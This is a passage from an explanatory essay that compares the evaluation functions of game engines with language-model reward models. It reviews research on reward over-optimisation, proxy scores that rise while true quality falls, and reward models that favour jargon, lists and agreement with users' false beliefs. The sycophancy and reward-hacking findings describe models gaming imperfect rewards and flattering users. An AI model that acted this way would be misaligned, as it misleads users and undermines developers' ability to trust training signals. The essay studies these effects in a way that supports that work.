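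The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier adversary. A new adversary was then trained from an early starting point, with less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo had 4,096. The adversary that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits had needed about a quarter of the computing used to train KataGo.

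Each defence worked well against the attacks used to train it but poorly against variations. To a human player, the new rings differed from the old ones only in details such as their size or the stones inside them, and were no harder to defend against. In a reply to *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, KataGo's developer cautioned against reading much into the particular variation one adversary happens to find.

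In the nine-round experiment, training adversaries to find new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the defences to block known ones. Tseng and colleagues suggested that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually supply a wide enough variety of them for a full defence. Another of their adversaries found a fault unrelated to rings. It induced the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

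### Fortresses

Chess engines have long had trouble with fortresses, in which the weaker side sets up a barrier that the stronger side cannot break, so the game is a draw however much material the stronger side has. A search may not reveal this, because the stronger side is far ahead in material at every leaf position. Searching 20 plies deeper only reaches positions with the same pieces on slightly different squares.

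*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested Stockfish on such positions. In one, Black has a queen, two rooks, a bishop and eight pawns against White's four pawns, a lead worth 26 pawns by Shannon's values. Black's queen, rooks and king are stuck behind Black's own pawns, and the position is a draw. Stockfish evaluated it correctly. When the researchers added a ninth black pawn, the position was still a draw, but Stockfish no longer evaluated it as one. The researchers suggested that engines may misjudge such positions once the material advantage passes some threshold.

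These positions are artificial (Black has nine pawns in the second one), so they show that the error exists but not how often it affects real games. The error is probably rare in real games, which would explain why it remained after match testing.

Stockfish 18's developers said it handles fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but gave no figures. They credited improvements to the search, including correction history, which uses patterns the search has found to adjust the network's evaluations during a game. For example, if deeper searches repeatedly show that the network scores a certain pawn arrangement too highly, Stockfish can lower the scores of similar positions without retraining the network.

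## Reward models as comparison training: what carries over from games

Stockfish's developers can test a new network in tens of thousands of games. Language model developers usually have no such test, so they still depend on people's choices, as game programmers once did.

The method reached language models mainly through fields other than games. Christiano and colleagues built on earlier work in which programs learned small control tasks from preferences. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to learning to rank, a technique for ordering search results by users' ratings or clicks. At least one researcher, Johannes Fürnkranz, both helped to fit chess evaluation functions to weak players' games and published on reinforcement learning from preferences.

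### From robots to language models

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because their comparisons were much more consistent than their scores. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained with the true reward.

The two clips usually started from different situations. Comparing them links the scores of those situations, much as Crafty's tuners linked positions from different games. Only one additive constant is then left undetermined for the whole task, and the researchers fixed it by shifting the scores to average zero.

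Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. This made the pairs like sibling positions, and the data didn't link the scores of summaries of different posts.

Stiennon and colleagues also took more care with their labelers, training them, answering their questions and giving them regular feedback. In an earlier project, labelers had liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. In the new project, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

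Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors as labelers and used requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. The training helped enough that labelers preferred the responses of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. However, most of the responses they had ranked for the reward model came from models trained only on demonstrations, and few came from models already trained with a reward model.

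The parts of the two methods correspond as follows.

| Game program | Language model |
|---|---|
| Position before the move | Prompt |
| Sibling positions after the legal moves | Alternative responses |
| Expert who chose a move | Labeler who chose a response |
| Evaluation function | Reward model |
| Search | Reinforcement learning |
| Leaf positions | Responses the policy produces in training |
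| Move agreement | Pairwise accuracy |
| Playing strength | Quality of the trained policy's responses |

The parallel between search and reinforcement learning is the loosest. A search starts again at every move and does not change the program's weights, while reinforcement learning permanently changes the policy. Both favour whatever scores highest, but minimax search also assumes an opponent who chooses the positions that score lowest for the program, which favours positions that the evaluation function underrates. Reinforcement learning has no opponent, so all the pressure is toward responses that the reward model overrates.

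### The constant under a penalty for drifting

Comparisons between responses leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, just as comparisons between sibling positions in backgammon left one for each parent position. Whether this matters depends on how developers use the scores.

Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy to maximize

R = r − β log(π / π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, π is the probability that the policy gives that response, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average of log(π / π₀) over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved.

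Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used a known formula for the best policy under this penalty:

π = π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀ × exp(r/β) over all possible responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, one can rewrite the average of R as

β log Z − β × (KL divergence between the policy and the formula's policy)

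The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, which the starting model gives with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Their scores are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.8 × e^0 = 0.8 and 0.2 × e^2 = 1.48, so the best policy gives the second response 1.48/2.28 = 65% of the time. Adding 3 to both scores multiplies both weights and their sum, Z, by e^6, so the second response's probability is still 65%.

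Each prompt has its own Z, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the best policy. The constant also shifts every policy's average score by the same amount, so even if the network can't represent the best policy, it doesn't affect which of the policies the network can represent scores highest. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof that needs the true reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

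The scale does matter, because doubling both scores in the example raises the second response's share from 65% to 93%. When labelers nearly always agree, the fitted gaps can become very large, and the same β then lets the policy drift much further.

The formula also shows that a policy's probabilities depend heavily on the ones it started with. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula and trained the policy directly on comparisons, using β log(π / π₀) as the score. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to seven in a billion adds as much to this score as raising it from 10% to 70%.

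In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model in this way to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The model ranked a correct route above an incorrect one in 99.3% of new pairs, but it couldn't generate a single correct route.

### Where the constant returns

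The constant matters again when someone uses the scores for anything besides choosing among responses to one prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to an easy history question, both correct, and two answers to a hard medical question, both wrong. If labelers prefer the better answer 73% of the time in each case, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 fit both pairs as well as any scores can. With those scores, a filter that releases every answer scoring above 1 would release a wrong medical answer.

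Picking the highest-scoring responses across many prompts has the same fault, because it will take too many from prompts with high constants. The zero point that Ouyang and colleagues set doesn't help, because it fixes one constant for the whole collection and leaves the differences between prompts undetermined.

A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so these constants won't be completely arbitrary, and a threshold may work tolerably on familiar prompts. To make the threshold reliable, developers need another kind of label, such as a judgement of whether each response is acceptable on its own. Similarly, game results gave the Othello program Logistello a zero point.

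Scoring intermediate steps is harder. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used reward models to judge steps in mathematical solutions, and that a model built to score complete responses can be adapted to score partial ones. But if labelers compared only complete responses, the partial scores were never directly tested. If they compared possible next steps, each unfinished solution acts as a separate prompt with its own constant. A search that compares steps from different unfinished solutions can then fail as function B did in the backgammon example, where it matched every expert choice but picked the worse move.

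*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test on simulated robots. A reward model estimated from camera images how much of a task a robot had completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot's policy received a reward of 1 for finishing the task, plus smaller rewards along the way based on changes in this estimate.

The model first learned from successful runs, with labels that rose steadily over time. The researchers then continued its training in several ways. One version also learned to tell successful runs from failed ones. Another learned from comparisons between moments in the same run, for example that progress is lower after the robot drops a cup than before. The table shows how well each version recognized lost progress, how widely its estimates ranged within a run, and how often the robot succeeded at four tasks.

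| Continued training | Losses recognized | Range of estimates | Average success during training | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 42% | 0.593 | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Time labels, comparisons of whole runs | 49% | 0.568 | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Time labels, comparisons within runs | 54% | 0.510 | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| Comparisons within runs only | 59% | 0.002 | 8.3% | 17.9% |

The version trained on whole runs picked the successful run in 95.0% of new pairs, and in 98.3% of the new pairs from the four tasks in the table. Yet robots trained with it did no better than robots trained with time labels alone. Comparing whole runs shows which run failed but not which step caused the failure.

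This is weaker evidence against preference scores than it may seem. The network had one output for comparing runs and another for estimating progress, and only the progress estimates were used as rewards. The experiment tested whether learning to rank whole runs would also improve the values of the steps within them, and on these tasks it did not. The results also varied widely across the five repetitions.

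The version trained only on comparisons within runs recognized the most losses, but its estimates hardly varied. In one failed run it got 15 of 16 comparisons right with estimates between 0.0013 and 0.0036, far too small to influence a policy that receives a reward of 1 for success. Deep Thought's tuning had also narrowed the range of its scores while matching more expert moves. In the reward model, the time labels prevented this narrowing.

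### Which comparisons a reward model needs

Comparisons can also leave gaps among the responses to a single prompt, as they did with the exposed king in the three-position chess example. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of such gaps called connectivity. Take two scoring functions that the model could learn, and let *d* be the difference between their scores for a response. Then calculate

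(average squared change in *d* between the two responses in a training pair) / (variance of *d* among test responses to the same prompt)

Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio across all pairs of functions. When it is low, two functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the test responses. Adding a constant for each prompt has no effect, because it changes neither the numerator nor the denominator.

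In the chess example, *f* and *g* differ only in the penalty for an exposed king, so *d* is −3 when White's king is exposed and 0 otherwise. If White's king is exposed in half the test positions, the variance of *d* is 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25. No training pair differed in whether the king was exposed, so the ratio is 0. If one pair in 100 did, the ratio would be 0.09/2.25 = 0.04. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the model's error that is inversely proportional to the connectivity, so it guarantees nothing when the connectivity is zero.

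Whether an error reverses the order of two responses also depends on the margin, the true gap between their scores. An error of 1.5 in the estimated gap can reverse the order when the margin is 0.2, but not when it is 2.

To test this on real data, the researchers trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, using new labels from another reward model.

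| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, while UltraFeedback covers a broader range of requests. The two safety datasets had larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity, and their models were less accurate. Connectivity doesn't fully explain accuracy, since HH-RLHF had nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. Four datasets are also too few to establish a pattern.

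Connectivity depends on the test responses, and reinforcement learning changes which responses the policy produces. Comparisons that cover the starting model's responses well may therefore cover the trained policy's poorly. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the Atari game Pong when they used comparisons only from the beginning of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

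### Where the analogy is weaker

The rules of a board game determine who wins. Game programmers found most of their errors through matches, and many eventually trained on game results instead of expert moves.

Some requests to language models also have checkable outcomes, such as a program that passes or fails its tests or a sum with a right answer. An essay or a piece of personal advice usually doesn't, so developers judge the trained policy by asking people again which response they prefer. If those people share a habit with the labelers who supplied the training data, the test will miss it, just as a test on more *Chess Informant* positions would probably have missed the annotators' habit that skewed Crafty's tuning.

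People's preferences are also part of the goal. A reader who prefers a shorter summary is not mistaken in the way that a grandmaster who prefers a losing move is. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. Where preferences define what is good, closer agreement with them is an improvement in itself, and predictions based on the record from games are too pessimistic. But labelers can also be wrong by their own standards. For example, a labeler who picks a confident false answer over a cautious true one probably wanted the true one.

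Different people may also want different things, and then no single score fits them all. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data altered so that no set of scores could reproduce the preferences. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when suitable scores existed. More comparisons reduced the error but couldn't eliminate it.

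A grandmaster calculates several moves ahead and can lose the game if the calculation is wrong. The chosen move therefore contains information about consequences that aren't visible on the board. A labeler judges a finished response and seldom learns whether its advice worked, so the labeler's choice depends more on how the response looks.

In other ways the labelers' data are better. A labeler has seen both responses, whereas a grandmaster may never have considered a move that the training counts as rejected. The data also include many bad responses, whereas games between masters contain few bad moves.

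Pretraining may be the most important technical difference. Deep Thought's evaluation function had about 100 features, and if the expert moves gave no information about one of them, its weight stayed at the value the programmers had set. A reward model starts as a language model that has already learned much about text, so it may score unfamiliar responses sensibly even when no training comparisons cover them.

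A reward model may generalize in ways that nobody chose. Razin and colleagues trained two types of reward model from the same language models, comparisons and loss. One calculated its scores from the network's internal representation of a response, and the other from the response's probability. The first type was usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, while the second did as well or better on mathematics and code. In shogi, too, the same expert moves produced very different piece values when researchers changed the details of the fitting.

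### Four predictions

If these differences don't outweigh the similarities, the record from games suggests four things about reward models.

1. Pairwise accuracy will stop tracking the usefulness of a reward model before accuracy reaches its peak. Deep Thought played best well before its agreement with grandmasters peaked. Early gains should still help, as they did in shogi and when Crafty started from bad weights. The prediction would be wrong if small gains in the accuracy of already good reward models reliably produced better policies.

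2. The most harmful errors will be in places where comparisons are rare and the optimiser goes. Both conditions matter. Bonanza won a championship with wildly wrong scores for positions that almost never arose, while KataGo lost nearly every game once an adversary steered it toward ring-shaped groups. A reward model's rare errors may therefore do little harm until a policy trains against it for long enough to reach them.

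3. New comparisons of the optimiser's own output will help more than the same number of additional comparisons of the old kind. In Tesauro and Sejnowski's backgammon network, a few positions made to correct a particular blunder fixed a fault that ordinary examples had not. One round of corrections is unlikely to be enough, because new adversaries still beat KataGo after its developers had trained it against the old ones.

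4. Faults will last longest where no outside result can expose them. Slotting remained standard among backgammon experts until computer playouts favoured another move. By this reasoning, developers should find errors sooner in reward models for code and mathematics than in those for advice or essays, where the people checking the responses may share the labelers' mistakes.

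## Pairwise accuracy and the quality of the trained model

The first prediction is that a reward model's pairwise accuracy will stop tracking its usefulness before accuracy peaks. Testing this requires a measure of the trained policy's quality, which matches provide in games. People can judge the policy's responses, but comparing dozens of policies this way is expensive, so several research groups have scored the responses with a second reward model instead.

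### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

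They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, they left the policy unchanged, sampled n responses from it, and kept the one with the highest proxy score. They used the KL divergence to measure how far each method moved from the starting model. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses to choose from, a small proxy picked the right answer, a sponge. The proxy scored it 0.23 and the gold model scored it 0.48. With 100 responses, the proxy picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole. The gold model scored this wrong answer 0.55, higher than the sponge, so it makes mistakes too.

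### Where the gold score peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the score rises early on, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

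For best-of-n, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values), the peak is at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, or the best of about 150 responses.

| Responses (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

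Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both follow a bell curve, and each contributes half the variance. Choosing a response with a proxy score 2 points higher then raises the gold score by 1 point on average, however high the proxy score is.

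### What raises the peak

Larger proxies reached higher peaks, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

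A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence from the starting model. Penalizing this divergence, as Stiennon and colleagues did, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

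They found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one after a larger experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold score closely followed

a + b√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants.

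The square root comes from a simplified model in which a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above the mean. Real reward models generalize to other responses, so the close fit doesn't prove that this explanation is right. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M instead of √(log M) fitted almost as well.

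Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. If the rule still held, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it only to 4.34. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a calculation that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy or use human preferences.

They also note that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in policies trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

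### Two kinds of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues held the reward model fixed while the policy changed. In the work on Deep Thought and the Crafty experiments, the evaluation function itself changed as it was fitted more and more closely to human choices. In both cases, a measured score kept rising after the quality it was meant to measure had begun to fall, but for different reasons.

| | Over-fitting the scorer to choices | Over-optimising the policy |
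|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The evaluation function or reward model | The policy |
| What stays fixed | The human choices | The reward model |
| What keeps rising | Agreement with those choices | The reward model's score |
| What eventually falls | The scorer's usefulness | The quality of the responses |

Even if a developer stops training a reward model at the best moment, a policy can still exploit the model's remaining errors. Pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't measure this, because it stays the same however much the policy changes.

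Game programs also optimise against a fixed evaluation function every time they search, yet searching deeper usually makes them stronger. A deeper search follows the rules of the game for more moves, so it finds captures and checkmates that the evaluation function missed. Drawing more responses from a language model adds no such information, because the same reward model scores them all. A closer parallel to optimising against a reward model is the adversarial program that trained against a fixed copy of KataGo until it found positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly.

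### Accuracy as a guide to the best reward model

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons did equally well in best-of-1,000 sampling, whether that loss came from model size or from more data. Held-out comparisons may therefore be a fair guide when the reward models are built alike and trained on the same judge's preferences.

Public reward models differ much more. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, higher scores on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test, correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

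In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They also had 113 reward models choose from the same 16 responses to each prompt in a separate set covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a model's test score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Most of these tasks had known answers, so the correlation is stronger evidence than agreement with a gold model.

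However, best-of-16 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of only about 1.8. It is also close to what the test measures, which is picking good responses from a fixed set. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

The test was much less informative when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Low scores were a rough sign of poor results. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, provided they came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from similar kinds of prompts. Results dropped sharply when either condition was not met, and some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy.

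### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, on nearly 10,000 prompts. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold judge. They measured each reward model's accuracy on pairs from the training prompts and on RewardBench 2, using ArmoRM's preferences as the correct answers.

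They also calculated regret, the share of the best available gain lost by choosing the most accurate reward model. The figures below are calculated from their results for each reward model. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy ranked the reward models perfectly, and −1 that it ranked them in reverse.

| Policy | Correlation, training prompts | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Regret, training prompts | Regret, RewardBench 2 |
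|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.14 | −0.24 | 26% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.11 | −0.40 | 18% | 24% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | −0.21 | −0.89 | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3% | 6% |

With only 13 reward models, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4. Only the OLMo correlation, −0.89, is clearly different from zero. The results show that accuracy was a poor guide to choosing among these models, but not that it is generally harmful.

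The same reward model could also have opposite effects on different policies. InternLM2's smallest reward model was right on 82.8% of the pairs from the training prompts, the sixth-best result. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain with OLMo, but it made the smaller Llama model much worse. A GPT model that compared the Llama model's responses from before and after training preferred the later ones only 0.9% of the time. An accuracy figure that is the same for every policy can't predict both results.

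### Errors that do little harm

Shang and colleagues explain part of this with a simplified mathematical model of training. In its simplest case, there is one prompt and the responses have nothing in common. Each response has a logit, a number that the policy converts into a probability, and training changes the logit at the rate

(probability of the response) × (its score − the policy's average score)

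If a bad response already scores below average, scoring it too low or slightly too high makes little difference, because training makes it less likely anyway. Errors on very improbable responses also matter little at first, because training changes a response's probability at a rate proportional to that probability. The proof of this second point covers only a limited amount of training, and the longer the training, the more improbable the response has to be. This fits with Gao and colleagues' finding that the damage appears only once the policy has moved some distance from its starting point.

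Some errors can even help. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true score of 1 and a probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad responses share the remaining 45% and score −1 each. The average score is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0, so the logits of the best and mediocre responses change at these rates:

best: 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05

mediocre: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.40

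The mediocre response gains eight times as fast, and the policy gets stuck on it for a long time. Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.9, and the rates become

best: 0.05 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.095

mediocre: 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9) = −0.05

The policy now moves straight to the best response, although the reward model is less accurate.

Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions, one much easier than the other. When they gave half credit for following one instruction, the model could end up learning only the easy one. When they gave credit only for following both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding partial credit can therefore help, but it is risky when full successes are rare.

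They also adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4.

### The spread of the scores

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both have the same accuracy. If the three responses are equally likely, the rates for the best one are 0.4/3 = 0.13 and 0.01/3 = 0.003, so the policy learns 40 times more slowly from the second model. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work proving that training slows in this way when the scores of a policy's responses have low variance.

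Multiplying all the scores by a constant can correct a narrow range, and Shang and colleagues rescaled the scores in each training batch. But each batch contained several prompts, and if scores differ widely between prompts, rescaling the batch can still leave small gaps between responses to the same prompt. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores, so these constants can affect training even though they don't affect accuracy.

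### When accuracy did predict the results

Accuracy predicted the results much better when Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with another judge, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the smaller Llama policy, the correlation between accuracy on the training prompts and the gain in gold score, calculated from their results in the same way, was 0.76.

Part of this correlation may come from similarity between the reward models and the judge. Five of the 13 reward models in that test came from the same Skywork series as the judge, and those five produced the five largest gains. Among the other eight, the correlation falls to about 0.5, which could easily be chance with so few models. Still, a test with one judge is not enough to show that accuracy is useless.

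*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence both for and against a link between pairwise accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. Its reward models, called POLAR, first learn to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model, then learn from human rankings. They score a response by comparing it with a reference answer. POLAR models beat five older reward models on most kinds of preference test and also trained better policies, so large differences in accuracy did carry over to the policies.

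The difference between POLAR's two sizes was less predictable. The models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, did about equally well at predicting preferences. In science and technology, for example, they beat the best older model by 24.9 and 26.2 percentage points. The policies they trained had these average scores on 20 benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | Trained with POLAR 1.8B | Trained with POLAR 7B |
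|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, 8B | 56.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 47.36 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 54.95 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 64.49 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

The larger reward model did better with all four policies, but the gap was less than 0.6 points for two of them. The clearest difference was with Llama, at 3.6 points.

Dou and colleagues also trained versions on the human rankings alone, skipping the first stage. These remained competitive at predicting preferences, but the InternLM3 policies trained with them scored 59.45 and 60.76, two to three points lower than with the full POLAR models. The first stage seems to improve the reward models in a way that matters for training policies but that the preference tests barely measure.

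### How far the parallel with games holds

As in games, correcting a poor scorer helps, but among scorers that are already good, higher agreement does little to predict the results. The first prediction holds to that extent. But these experiments mostly compare different reward models. To find out whether extra fitting makes a good scorer worse, one has to follow a single function as it is fitted further, as Deep Thought's team and Crafty's tuners did.

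Malik and colleagues came closest to such a test. Developers usually train a reward model on its comparisons only once, to avoid over-fitting. Eight of the 18 best models in their experiments were trained on the comparisons twice, and some of the reward models that worked well in reinforcement learning were also trained for more than one pass. The researchers saw no general harm from the extra training, but two passes may be too few to reveal a decline like Deep Thought's, which began only after ten or more rounds of fitting.

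Game programmers tuned an evaluation function for a particular program and tested it there, whereas a language model developer can download a reward model that its makers never tried with the developer's policy. A high accuracy score doesn't show that the two will work together. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the top reward model's training recipe to build one suited to their own policy, rather than simply download that model for reinforcement learning.

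## How faults in reward models are found and corrected

To find out which responses a reward model overrates, which an accuracy score doesn't show, researchers change one feature of a response, keep the rest as similar as they can, and check whether the model scores the new version higher. If people also compare the two versions, researchers can see whether people share the model's preference or the model exaggerates it.

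### Lists, jargon and length

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite responses to 100 questions to increase that feature, and three people judged each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, then scored the pairs.

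The models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose that version about as often. In a sample of the training data, when only one response in a pair had a list, labelers had picked that response 65.5% of the time.

The reward models overrated jargon. In training pairs where one response had jargon, labelers had picked that response only 54.4% of the time, but the models scored the response with jargon higher much more often than the people in the test chose it. For both jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the majority choice of the judges on more than half of the pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models.

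The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, though their choices often differed from people's. They chose the version that agreed more with the user about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, so a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would have disagreed on about 50%.

Newer reward models can have the opposite fault with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer (171 words on average) and a long correct answer (477 words on average). An older model picked the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did so less often when it was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer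 to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Fein and colleagues also tested what happened when the user suggested an answer. They kept only the questions that each model got right without a suggestion, so a perfect model would favour the right answer whatever the user suggested.

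| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 24% | 96% |

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found a similar fault by a different method. For each question in which the user stated a false belief, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. When the researchers sampled more responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

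They trace the fault to the labelers with a calculation. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, let P be the share of labelers who prefer the agreeing one. Then compute

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labelers' choices, the reward model will give agreeing responses a higher average score exactly when B is positive. B can be negative even when most labelers prefer the agreeing response in most pairs. For example, 60% of labelers might prefer it in nine pairs out of ten, while only 1% do in the tenth because it is blatantly false. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so B is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 = −0.09.

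How much harm an error in the reward model does also depends on how often the policy agrees with false beliefs to begin with. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1 point more than every correction, and β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, is 1. A policy that starts out agreeing with false beliefs 20% of the time will end up doing so 40% of the time, while one that starts at 0.1% will reach only 0.27%.

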